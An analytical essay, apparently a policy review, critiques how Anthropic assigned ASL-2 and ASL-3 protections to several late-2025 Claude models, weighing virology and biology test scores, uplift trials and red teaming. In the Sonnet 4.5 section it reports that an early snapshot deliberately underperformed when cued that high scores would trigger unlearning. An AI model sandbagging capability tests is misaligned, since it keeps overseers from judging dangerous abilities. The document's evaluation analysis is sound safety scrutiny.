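The October figure comes from Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* and the November figure from the card for Opus 4.5, where Anthropic reported it to three decimal places. Anthropic gave no reasons for the changes alongside the scores. Repeated runs or small changes in scoring could explain all of them.

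The changes are harmless in themselves, but about as large as the differences between the two models. Opus 4.1 scores higher than Opus 4 in creative biology by 0.01 on the August figures and 0.03 on the September ones. On the second virology task, it scores lower by 0.05 or 0.08, depending on which score for Opus 4 is right. The figures support the claim that the two models are about equally capable in biology, but are too imprecise to show finer differences.

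### What similarity to Opus 4 establishes about ASL-4

Anthropic hardly needed the comparison for the ASL-3 decision. It had been unable to rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and it gave Opus 4.1 the same protections. Those would have been in place even if the tests had underestimated Opus 4.1.

Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.1 did not need ASL-4 rested entirely on a comparison with Opus 4. Anthropic had judged Opus 4 to be well below the CBRN-4 threshold, and Opus 4.1 showed no significant difference from it on the relevant tests, so Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.1 was well below the threshold too. The argument fails if the tests were not sensitive enough to detect a real difference, or if Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.

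The creative biology test could not reliably detect small improvements. Each score had a margin of error of 0.09. If these margins are 95% intervals and the two results are independent, the scores needed to differ by about 0.13 (√(0.09² + 0.09²)) to be clearly distinguishable. The entire rise from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5 was 0.11. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison could have been more sensitive, but Anthropic did not publish one. Opus 4.1 could therefore have improved at creative biology as much as Anthropic's models did over most of a year, and the published scores might still have shown no significant difference.

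The evidence behind the Opus 4 finding was itself fairly limited. It came from the same two automated tests and from one expert in bioengineering and biosecurity, who questioned helpful-only versions of the model over two days. The expert found that Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic considered far from the threshold. The two models' automated results were also similar. The full assessment of Opus 4 had therefore relied heavily on a comparison with the older Sonnet 3.7, and the case for Opus 4.1 indirectly relied on it too.

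Later evidence suggests that this chain hid some progress. In November 2025, Anthropic published results from a trial in which experts with PhDs wrote protocols for a difficult virology task, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Those with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as their control group, and those with Sonnet 3.7 scored 1.32 times as high as theirs. The published averages imply that the two control groups scored about 0.27 and 0.31, so the results are not perfectly comparable. Still, the gap is sizeable, given that the two models had scored similarly on the automated tests and the expert had found them much alike. Anthropic repeated only the automated tests for Opus 4.1, so it could have missed a similar gap between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

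The trial also supports Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4. The uplift was below the twofold mark the company set in advance as an important signal, and the protocols contained an average of 8.36 critical failures out of 18 possible. By design, even one such failure would probably have made a protocol useless. Anthropic did not include the trial in the May card or the August addendum and has not said when the trial took place, so the company may not have had this evidence when it released Opus 4.1.

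Anthropic was probably right that Opus 4.1 did not need ASL-4. The best reasons to think so are that it came soon after Opus 4 and that its test results showed no dramatic improvement. Scores rose on some tests and fell on others, in biology and elsewhere. A model that had improved so little in general is unlikely to have become dramatically more useful to a state weapons programme. Anthropic later judged that Opus 4.5, a stronger model, was also below CBRN-4, which supports the same conclusion if that judgement is accepted. The two ASL-4 tests add only a little evidence.

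The similarity between the two models more directly supports the conclusion that releasing Opus 4.1 would add little risk. If Opus 4 was already on the market with the same protections, this would hold whether or not the May assessment was correct. But Anthropic's policy requires judging how far a model is from CBRN-4, not how much risk its release adds. A mistake about Opus 4 would have carried over to Opus 4.1, and comparing the two could not have exposed it.

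Anthropic has continued to compare new models with existing ones under later versions of its policy. In May 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance capabilities beyond those of Anthropic's most capable model. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the strongest model it then offered to the general public.

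## Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025: ASL-4 ruled out on automated tests alone

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, eight weeks after Opus 4.1. Anthropic gave the new model ASL-3 protections because it matched or beat Opus 4.1 on many tests, and wrote that it could "confidently rule out" ASL-4 capabilities. In biology, Anthropic reached that conclusion without an uplift trial or expert red teaming, relying mainly on six computational tasks. The model fell clearly short on only three.

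### Why a Sonnet model moved up to ASL-3

Sonnet is the middle tier of Anthropic's range, below Opus. Sonnet 4.5 was the first Sonnet model to get ASL-3 protections; Anthropic had left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 in May. Anthropic prepared for ASL-3 in advance because it expected Sonnet 4.5 to compare well with Opus 4.1. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the decision.

| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
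|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.635 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | – | 41.1% | 42.9% | 39.7% |
| Creative biology, average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Creative biology, best of 30 answers | 0.74 | 0.81 | similar to Sonnet 4.5 | 0.79 |

Sonnet 4.5 improved most on the long-form virology tasks. Its gain over Opus 4.1 on the second task is partly an artefact, because Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 without a helpful-only version, but Sonnet 4.5 also beat Opus 4 by 0.13. It did slightly better than both Opus models on DNA screening and slightly worse on the Virology Capabilities Test. On LAB-Bench it was about level with Opus 4.1, apart from a small drop on molecular cloning.

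Sonnet 4.5 improved far more over Sonnet 4, the model it replaced, than over Opus. It scored 0.34 higher than Sonnet 4 on the first virology task. Anthropic would have had to explain that rise if it had treated Sonnet 4.5 as a routine update to an ASL-2 model. Comparing it with Opus was the more cautious choice.

As with both Opus models, Anthropic applied ASL-3 as a precaution because it could not rule out that Sonnet 4.5 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Sonnet 4.5 was also the first Claude model to pass the 80% rule-in mark on both virology tasks, but Anthropic did not discuss the implications of this result. The protections would have been the same if Anthropic had concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. The omission matters more for ASL-4, because the stronger the evidence that a model has passed the lower threshold, the more evidence one would want that it has not reached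 the higher one.

The classifiers that came with ASL-3 sometimes blocked harmless conversations, though Anthropic had halved the rate of these false alarms since May. In the release announcement, Anthropic said that people whose conversations were interrupted could continue with Sonnet 4, which it described as posing "a lower CBRN risk". Anthropic later released the next Sonnet model, 4.6, under ASL-3 as well.

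### A larger update with the same exemption

Like Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 was exempt from a full assessment. Only four months had passed since the last one, so the exemption depended on whether effective compute had grown less than fourfold. Anthropic again published no estimate of that growth.

For Opus 4.1, the small size of the update in almost every field had been good evidence that nothing dramatic had changed in biology either. That argument is weaker for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic described "substantial capability improvements" in areas such as reasoning and mathematics, and some of its AI research tests showed large gains:

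- When asked to speed up the training of a small language model, Sonnet 4.5 achieved an average speedup of 5.5 times, compared with 2.5 times for Opus 4.1. It was the first Claude model to pass the expert mark of 4 times.
- On the hardest version of a task about optimising low-level code, its best run was 108 times faster than the starting point. The best run from Opus 4.1 was 66 times faster.
- On hard software problems it improved only slightly, from 43.8% to 45.3%.

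None of this shows a fourfold gain in effective compute. Speedups on single tasks measure it poorly, and the software result suggests a modest change. Anthropic may well have followed its policy, but the policy only determines when a full assessment is due. "Confidently rule out" is a claim about what the model could do, so it needs separate evidence.

### One answer or the best of thirty

Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.48 ± 0.08 on creative biology, the weaker of the two automated tests for CBRN-4, but scored 0.79 on the best of 30 answers. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which answers were correct.

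If each answer is either right or wrong, the second score of 0.79 implies that the model got about a fifth of the questions wrong in all 30 attempts. It was right about 61% of the time on the others (0.48 ÷ 0.79). With a 48% chance on every question, it would almost certainly have got each one right at least once, and the second score would have been close to 1.

This weakens Anthropic's reason a little. If a model gets a question right more often than not, an attacker can ask it many times and pick the most common answer without checking anything. That might not work for open-ended engineering problems, where no two answers are alike. Anthropic's reason also applies better to a novice than to the CBRN-4 attacker, a state programme with trained biologists and laboratories. Such a team could discard some of the bad ideas, although testing the rest would take time and money. For a state programme,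 the most realistic score is probably between 0.48 and 0.79.

However, the choice made no difference to the decision, because Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as the Opus models on both measures.

The choice of comparison models is a bigger problem. In May, Anthropic compared new models with Sonnet 3.7, but in September it gave only the scores of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. If the comparison models change with each release, the test can miss slow progress. The change was harmless here, because Sonnet 4.5's score was also within the margin of error of Sonnet 3.7's (0.41 ± 0.10).

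### The six tasks behind the decision

The case for ruling out ASL-4 therefore depended on the computational biology tasks, which Anthropic named as the tests it had used to do so. Anthropic counts a result as evidence against ASL-4 if the model's average stays below the task's lower bound.

In May, Anthropic had singled out tasks 2 and 4 for having many outputs above that bound, so the four tasks its models had clearly failed must have been 1, 3, 5 and 6.

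| Task | Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May | Sonnet 4.5, September |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clearly below the lower bound | Clearly below the lower bound |
| 2 | Half of outputs above the lower bound | No separate discussion; average no higher than before |
| 3 | Clearly below the lower bound | Some outputs above the lower bound; average up, but below the upper bound |
| 4 | Many outputs above the lower bound | Some outputs above the lower bound; average up, but below the upper bound |
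| 5 | Clearly below the lower bound | Clearly below the lower bound, though some attempts exceeded it |
| 6 | Clearly below the lower bound | Clearly below the lower bound |

Opus 4.1 had also been below the bound on four tasks. The difference in September was task 3, which earlier models had clearly been unable to do. Anthropic's published results suggest that Sonnet 4.5 completed it in somewhere between a quarter and a half of its attempts. Each attempt scores either 0 or 1, so the wide spread Anthropic reported in the middle half of the results means that at least a quarter of the attempts succeeded. The median was below the upper bound, so no more than about half did.

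Anthropic also changed the standard for tasks 3 and 4. Its rule refers to the lower bound, but it reported only that the average scores on these tasks were below the upper bound. A score between the two bounds shows neither clear failure nor clear success, so it cannot rule out ASL-4.

Anthropic's conclusions about the results are in some tension with each other. In May it had described Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as "substantially far away" from helping to accelerate computational work on pathogens. In September it wrote that Sonnet 4.5 was "trending towards" that ability but remained "well below" the rule-out thresholds. "Well below" is hard to reconcile with the results, because the model was clearly below the bound on only three of the six tasks. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic repeated word for word its statement from May that it believed its models were "significantly far away" from the CBRN-4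 threshold.

### Whether three out of six is enough

The best argument for Anthropic's reading is that the tasks are meant to capture the range of abilities a model would need to greatly accelerate research on pathogens. If a model needs all of these abilities, clear failure on even one task shows that it cannot yet do this. On this view, the drop from four clear failures to three matters little.

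Several details of the results also favour Anthropic:

- Leaked answers probably inflated some of the high scores. Anthropic thought they explained the attempts at task 5 that exceeded the bound.
- The average rose on only two tasks. On the other four it was about the same as before or lower.
- Refusals probably did not depress the scores. Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than earlier models to refuse harmful requests, but Anthropic used a helpful-only version for these tasks and published its higher scores.
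- The tasks are short. Doing half of them would still leave a model a long way from transforming a state weapons programme.

The first point is weaker for task 3 than for task 5. Earlier models could have found leaked answers too, so leakage alone does not explain why Sonnet 4.5 did better. It might explain the gain if Sonnet 4.5 searched more skilfully or had seen more of the answers in training, since its training data ran to July 2025. Anthropic did not report how much of the gain on task 3 came from leaked answers.

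The argument that a model needs every ability is also flawed because CBRN-4 is about helping a team that already has experts, who could use the model for the tasks it does well and do the rest themselves. A tool that reliably handled three of six difficult steps could save such a team a lot of time, and Anthropic's definition of the threshold includes substantially accelerating existing processes. Sonnet 4.5 was unreliable on the tasks where it had improved, which is a better reason to doubt that it had reached the threshold.

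A rule-out test is also valid only if the model was trying. Sonnet 4.5 often noticed when it was being tested. Apollo Research, a non-profit that studies deception by AI models, tested an early snapshot and found that it deliberately underperformed when it had clues that a high score would lead to "unlearning", the removal of the ability. Anthropic checked data from its own dangerous-capability tests, by hand and with an older Claude model, and found no sign that the model was being deceptive or knew it was being tested. The check was small, but nothing published suggests that the model held back in biology.

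Sonnet 4.5 was probably below CBRN-4. The threshold is demanding, and the model still clearly failed tasks well short of it. But "confidently" is too strong a word for the results of the six tasks, because only three of them counted against ASL-4 under Anthropic's own rule. Anthropic was also relying more heavily on this set of tests, even though it had become less informative since May.

### The evidence that was missing

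In May, Anthropic had much more evidence. Besides the expert's session with Opus 4 and the trial of plans for acquiring a weapon, the US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model before release, and Anthropic listed CBRN among the subjects they covered.

The outside testing that Anthropic reported for Sonnet 4.5, by the UK institute and Apollo Research, covered only misalignment, meaning whether the model might deceive people or resist being replaced. The UK institute received its snapshot on 22 September, a week before the release. In the August addendum, Anthropic said that it arranged no new government tests. The September card includes neither such a statement nor any results from government tests in biology.

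Anthropic wrote that its approach had allowed a "timely" decision. Trials with human participants are slow, and few companies ran them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI developers published in July, only Anthropic had reported one. Omitting a trial for Sonnet 4.5 was therefore normal for the industry, but Anthropic had done more testing with people for Opus 4 four months earlier, even though Sonnet 4.5 was stronger in several respects. Expert red teaming would have been a quicker way to fill part of the gap, since the session on Opus 4 had taken one expert two days. For Opus 4.5, in November, Anthropic again gathered human evidence on CBRN-4, through a virology trial, expert red teaming and further red teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

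Outside reaction to the biology decision was limited. The day after the release, the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, accepted Anthropic's decision to rule out ASL-4 because the model "very clearly wasn't a big enough jump". He thought any dispute would be with the policy, not the tests. But he noticed that Sonnet 4.5 was "starting to creep into range" of several ASL-4 rule-out thresholds, and he thought Anthropic took too lightly the possibility that a model would reach them within months. He also remarked on CAISI's absence from the alignment testing, which he presumed was the agency's failure.

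*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) reached a similar verdict on a much later model. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably did not meet the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but thought this level of evaluation would probably be too shallow for more powerful models. They urged Anthropic to run more tests with human participants and to commission independent risk assessments.

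## Claude Haiku 4.5, October 2025: why it was released under ASL-2

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in mid-October 2025, two weeks after Sonnet 4.5, with the lighter ASL-2 protections. A mistake in judging whether it had reached the CBRN-3 threshold would therefore have mattered more than for the other three models, which had ASL-3 protections anyway. Anthropic justified the decision with automated tests and a comparison with Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2 in May.

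### The argument and the scores

Anthropic reasoned in four steps:

1. Haiku 4.5 belongs to a smaller class of model, so automated tests aimed at ruling out the need for ASL-3 were enough.
2. It scored at or below Sonnet 4 on most of the biology tests for CBRN-3.
3. Sonnet 4 was already under ASL-2.
4. Haiku 4.5 therefore did not need ASL-3.

Haiku 4.5's small size explains the lighter testing, but the size is weak evidence of safety. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, advertised coding performance similar to Sonnet 4's at a third of the cost and more than twice the speed. A small model that matches a larger one at coding may also match it in biology, so the ASL-2 decision depended on the test scores.

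| Test | Sonnet 4 (ASL-2) | Haiku 4.5 (ASL-2) | Opus 4.1 (ASL-3) | Sonnet 4.5 (ASL-3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| LAB-Bench: protocols | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | – |
| LAB-Bench: DNA sequences | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.71 | – |
| LAB-Bench: cloning | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.56 | – |
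| LAB-Bench: figures | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.46 | – |
| DNA screening, criterion 3 | 0.84 | 0.94 | – | 0.97 |
| DNA screening, criterion 4 | – | 0.50 | – | 0.42 |

Anthropic wrote that Haiku 4.5 was "clearly below" Sonnet 4 on three of the five tests: LAB-Bench, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and virology task 2. The gap was large only on task 2. Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.57 across the four parts of LAB-Bench, and Sonnet 4 averaged 0.58. Their VCT scores differed by 0.04, and Anthropic published no margins of error.

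Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 were about equal on two tests. Haiku 4.5 was much worse on one virology task, better on the other, and slightly better on DNA screening. These results still support Anthropic's claim that the models were comparable, as do results outside biology. Haiku 4.5 solved 36.6% of a set of hard software problems, compared with 36.7% for Sonnet 4, and 15 of 32 security challenges, compared with 22 for Sonnet 4.

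LAB-Bench adds little support for releasing Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, because scores barely differ between the models Anthropic put under ASL-3 and those it did not. Haiku 4.5 equalled Opus 4.1, an ASL-3 model, on protocols and beat it on figures.

### The two results that went the other way

Haiku 4.5 scored 0.16 higher than Sonnet 4 on virology task 1. Anthropic gave three reasons not to worry:

- **Source of the gain.** Most of it came from one part of the task, designing genetic sequences, where the score rose from 0.70 to 0.87. On laboratory protocols the models were nearly level, at 0.88 and 0.86.
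- **Distance from the ASL-3 models.** Anthropic described the score as still well below those of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.
- **The other virology task.** Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.19 for sequence design on task 2, so Anthropic concluded that it was "not robustly capable" of this kind of work.

The first point shows where the gain occurred, but the gain is still real. The second is generous to the model, since Haiku 4.5's score was nearly two-thirds of the way from Sonnet 4's to Opus 4.1's (0.16 of the 0.25 gap). Task 1 was also the virology test with the largest gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in May.

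The third point is stronger if the tests measure a general skill at sequence design, because one good result and one very bad one would then suggest that the skill is unreliable. But the two tasks concern different pathogens. An attacker needs only one weapon and might choose the pathogen on which the model performs best, in which case failure on the other would not be an obstacle.

On DNA screening, both models got full marks on three of the five criteria. On criterion 3, Haiku 4.5 improved on a score that was already close to the maximum. On criterion 4, it scored 0.50. Anthropic described this as slightly higher than previous models' scores but still not reliable. It was also higher than the 0.42 Anthropic reported for Sonnet 4.5, which was under ASL-3.

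These averages are hard to interpret because they don't show whether any single design met every criterion, which is the result that matters. Anthropic did not report that result for Haiku 4.5, and the card does not explain the scoring. The averages cannot simply be the percentages of one set of designs that met each criterion. If they were, at least 44% of the designs would have met all five, and Anthropic could hardly have called the model well below the threshold.

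### Whether the model was "well below" the thresholds

Anthropic concluded that Haiku 4.5 "remained well below ASL-3 thresholds across all domains of concern". The marks that Anthropic had published a few weeks earlier, in the Sonnet 4.5 card, give a more mixed picture:

- **VCT:** 0.32 is above the expert average of 0.221, so the test could not rule the ability out.
- **Virology task 1:** 0.76 falls in the middle zone that calls for more evidence, 0.04 short of the rule-in mark.
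- **Virology task 2:** 0.17 is far below 0.50 and counts as ruling the ability out.
- **LAB-Bench:** the model was below human level on figures, so it did not reach the mark.
- **DNA screening:** the model did not reliably pass criterion 4, so it presumably did not reach the mark either.

"Well below" is accurate for only one of these five results. The model came close to the upper mark on another and passed it on the VCT. Anthropic was more careful in its detailed discussion, where it wrote that the results "taken in aggregate" were sufficient to rule out the need for ASL-3. That judgement rests mainly on the model's resemblance to Sonnet 4.

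Anthropic could have made the stronger argument that, by the logic of rule-out tests, the clear failure on virology task 2 might have been enough on its own. The difference in pathogens weakens this argument too, and the score itself is in some doubt.

Anthropic did not specify whether the single snapshot behind Haiku 4.5's published scores had safety training. If it did, refusals may have lowered the score for sequence design. In May, Anthropic had needed a helpful-only version of Sonnet 4 to complete task 2.

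A smaller model may be bad at the task, and the fall from 0.69 to 0.19 for sequence design is too large to attribute to refusals without evidence. Haiku 4.5 also scored 0.87 for the protocols in the same task, so it did not refuse all of it. But this was the only test on which it did much worse than Sonnet 4, and the result would have been much more convincing with a sentence on whether refusals affected the score.

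### Why Sonnet 4 was at ASL-2

The comparison supports ASL-2 only to the extent that the original decision about Sonnet 4 was sound. The automated tests had not settled that decision. For example, Sonnet 4 matched Opus 4 on Deloitte's 33 questions about biological weapons, with 17 answers better than the experts'. The case for putting Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 depended on the trial of weapons plans and on expert red teaming.

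In the trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft their plans. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Sonnet 4 was well below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 and only a little above the older Sonnet 3.7, at 1.53. Every participant had at least one critical failure.

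The trial was small, and the ratio is sensitive to the control group's score. If the control group had averaged 15%, which is within the margin Anthropic gave, the same 42% would have produced a ratio of 2.8. Anthropic also acknowledged that participants had used an earlier and probably less capable snapshot of Sonnet 4. It planned more analysis and testing but did not expect the results to change its decision.

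For the red teaming, biosecurity specialists from Deloitte questioned the models, including helpful-only versions, over three days. They found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process. Sonnet 4 was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, with improvements in some parts but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

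The trial and the specialists' ranking together gave reasonable support for ASL-2. The trial was too small to justify the decision alone, but the specialists reached the same ranking by a different method. In both, Sonnet 4 was closer to Sonnet 3.7 than to Opus 4.

### What the comparison could carry over to Haiku 4.5

In May, Sonnet 4's virology results fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's own rule called for more evidence, and the company obtained it from people. Haiku 4.5 also landed in the middle zone, on task 1, with a higher score than Sonnet 4. This time Anthropic relied on the comparison instead of gathering more evidence. It ran no human trial or expert red teaming and arranged no testing by government partners.

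That would be fine if the automated tests could predict how much a model helps people. The May results give mixed support for this. Opus 4 scored far above Sonnet 4 on virology task 1, as it did in the trial, but the weapons questions showed no difference between them. Haiku 4.5 might have helped novices noticeably more than Sonnet 4 did if task 1 is the better guide, but would have helped them less if task 2 is. A few days of red teaming could have shown which was right, at modest expense for a product on this scale.

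The comparison also allows standards to drift. Anthropic justified ASL-2 for Sonnet 4 partly by its similarity to Sonnet 3.7, and then for Haiku 4.5 by its similarity to Sonnet 4. The score on virology task 1 rose from 0.60 for Sonnet 4 to 0.76 for Haiku 4.5. A further increase of 0.05 would seem minor compared with Haiku 4.5, but would take a model past the 0.80 mark.

Anthropic had other evidence that might have helped, from the CBRN-4 tests it ran as a precaution. It reported that Haiku 4.5 scored "clearly below" Sonnet 4 on all of them, but published no numbers. Sonnet 4 had averaged 0.37 ± 0.08 on creative biology, so if Haiku 4.5 had a similar margin of error, it would have needed to score about 0.26 or less to be clearly lower. Such a score would have been good evidence that the smaller model was weaker in biology generally. Readers can't check whether Haiku 4.5 scored that low, and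 Anthropic used the same phrase for a difference of 0.04 on the VCT.

Haiku 4.5 probably belonged at the same safety level as Sonnet 4. Its general abilities were similar or lower, and it scored higher in biology on only a few tests. As with Opus 4.1, releasing a model so similar to one already on the market would also have added little risk. But the tests did not rule out a meaningful difference on the one task where Haiku 4.5 improved most, and Anthropic described the result with more confidence than the tests supported.

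### What ASL-2 meant for users and for misuse

Anthropic said in the launch post that it chose the lower level because the model posed "only limited risks" in the production of CBRN weapons. It made Haiku 4.5 available to all users immediately, including through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, and offered it to developers as a direct replacement for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4.

The main safeguard Haiku 4.5 lacked was real-time classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company monitors activity on all its models for signs of misuse, including dangerous uses of biology. A harmful request to Haiku 4.5 would therefore be stopped only if the model refused, as it was trained to, though Anthropic might notice the request afterwards. Classifiers also would not interrupt harmless work by ordinary users, including biologists.

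Those refusals were good overall but less consistent on biological weapons. In tests of clearly harmful requests on many subjects, Haiku 4.5 responded harmlessly 99.38% of the time, compared with 99.72% for its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. The difference was not statistically significant. The two models differed mainly on scientific topics such as biological and radiological weapons, where Haiku 4.5 occasionally gave high-level information, apparently because it treated the requests as academic. When asked about making the smallpox virus, for example, it gave long caveats and legal warnings followed by a theoretical outline, whereas Haiku 3.5 refused.

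Anthropic judged that the information was not nearly detailed enough to be harmful. This is plausible, since an attacker who needs months of practical help gains little from an outline. But the company also wrote that it was working on more consistent refusals for future launches, so it released Haiku 4.5 knowing that its refusals were inconsistent. Under ASL-3, classifiers would probably have blocked these responses. When Anthropic reran biology prompts on Opus 4 in May with the ASL-3 protections on, the protections blocked every harmful response.

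Haiku 4.5 also refused only 0.02% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, compared with 4.26% for Haiku 3.5. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some risk areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed no more than 5% of the time in any. In conversations about biological weapons, Haiku 4.5 more often detected when a user drifted away from the legitimate purpose they had claimed. Such drift is closer to how a patient attacker would behave than a single blunt question is.

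### Later evidence from a real laboratory

Anthropic's trial of weapons plans tested what people could write, but Anthropic had little evidence on whether models of that period could help a beginner with laboratory work. In 2024 it had run a pilot in which eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that practical know-how might be less of a barrier than many experts thought. It then co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics.

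The results of what appears to be that study came out four months after Haiku 4.5 was released. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The Forum and Sentinel Bio helped fund it. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

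The researchers gave 76 participants internet access without AI and 77 internet access plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Claude models, which included Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, ran without safety classifiers. All participants first had four hours of training in using language models, but apart from safety training they received no instruction in the laboratory work. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

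The main outcome was success on all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) and five of those without it (6.6%) succeeded. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work:

- **Cell culture.** 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.
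- **Partial progress.** A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- **All tasks together.** A statistical model fitted after the trial estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The cell culture result is weaker than its P-value suggests, because the researchers used one-sided tests and did not correct for testing several tasks. The pooled estimate is probably the better guide, and it is compatible with anything from mild harm to a substantial benefit.

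Participants' accounts help explain the small effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a technique should look. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA assembly task, and beginners may not have known enough to spot the errors. People who used the models more did not do better at cell culture.

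The trial supports Anthropic's decision indirectly. Participants could use several of the best models available, including Sonnet 4. If access to all of them did not help many more novices finish the work, a model about as capable as Sonnet 4 probably would not have either. However, Claude models accounted for only about a quarter of the text the AI group generated, and the trial cannot isolate the effect of any one model.

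The trial's biggest weakness is low statistical power. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result therefore makes a very large effect unlikely, but a smaller effect that would still matter is possible.

The trial also differed from the situation CBRN-3 describes. The attacker Anthropic imagines has up to a year, while participants had about 156 hours. The researchers simplified some tasks, supplied the laboratory and materials, and did not ask anyone to join the steps into one project. An attacker would face more obstacles but could also practise for longer and learn to use the models better. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

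Another study from the same month shows how much the answer depends on the type of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices, with and without AI models from the same period, on biology problems that they could solve at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or about 3.4 times. The published figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the VCT, novices with AI scored 0.277, above the expert average, and those without scored 0.051.

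The exception was a long-form virology test, similar in name and purpose to Anthropic's. Novices with AI scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, but the difference was not significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of the advantage of having a model. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and their scoring may differ from Anthropic's. Still, people with the right paper and no AI scored above 0.50 on this kind of test, so a middling score like Haiku 4.5's 0.76 doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives an attacker much help beyond what the internet offers.

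## Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025: automated tests and expert red teaming

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5. It gave the model ASL-3 protections and decided ASL-4 was unnecessary. This time it did a full assessment, with both automated tests and tests involving people. It needed both because few of its automated biology tests could still show that a model was too weak to help a state weapons programme.

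### What the full assessment added

Anthropic wrote that the model's strong results on many tests called for a full assessment. It added four sources of evidence that it had not had for Sonnet 4.5, all concerning CBRN-4:

- **Bioinformatics test.** This automated test covers basic analysis of biological data.
- **Expert red teaming.** A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity questioned the model over two days.
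- **Government red teaming.** The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, probed the model during a one-week window.
- **Uplift trial.** Experts with PhDs wrote virology protocols with or without the model, and the uplift fell just short of the mark Anthropic had set in advance.

In May, Anthropic had also tested how much Opus 4 could help novices, through the trial of weapons plans and Deloitte's red teaming. It repeated neither for Opus 4.5. This did not affect the safety level, since the model was going to have ASL-3 protections anyway. But the public has no estimate of how much more a novice could gain from Opus 4.5 than from Opus 4, which matters because the more a model can help, the more harm could result if its protections fail.

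Anthropic also gave a different reason for the ASL-3 decision. The *Claude 4.1 System Card* had called the protections precautionary in August, but in November Anthropic based them on the model's "demonstrated capabilities". Opus 4.5 had passed the 80% rule-in mark on both virology tasks, as Sonnet 4.5 had. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, considered the CBRN-3 tests clearly rule-in by this point. He objected to Anthropic's position that a high score on a rule-in test does not automatically settle the safety level, and thought it should except in extraordinary circumstances. The dispute had no practical effect at CBRN-3, where the protections already existed, but it could have a large effect at CBRN-4.

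Red teaming and uplift trials take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.5 instead of the released model. Based on a comparison of their automated scores, Anthropic was confident that this version performed as well as the released one. Such comparisons can miss important differences. Opus 4 and Sonnet 3.7 scored similarly on the automated tests for CBRN-4 but differed considerably in how much they helped experts. Two snapshots of one model are probably much more alike than two separate models, so any error here is likely to be small.

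### The automated scores

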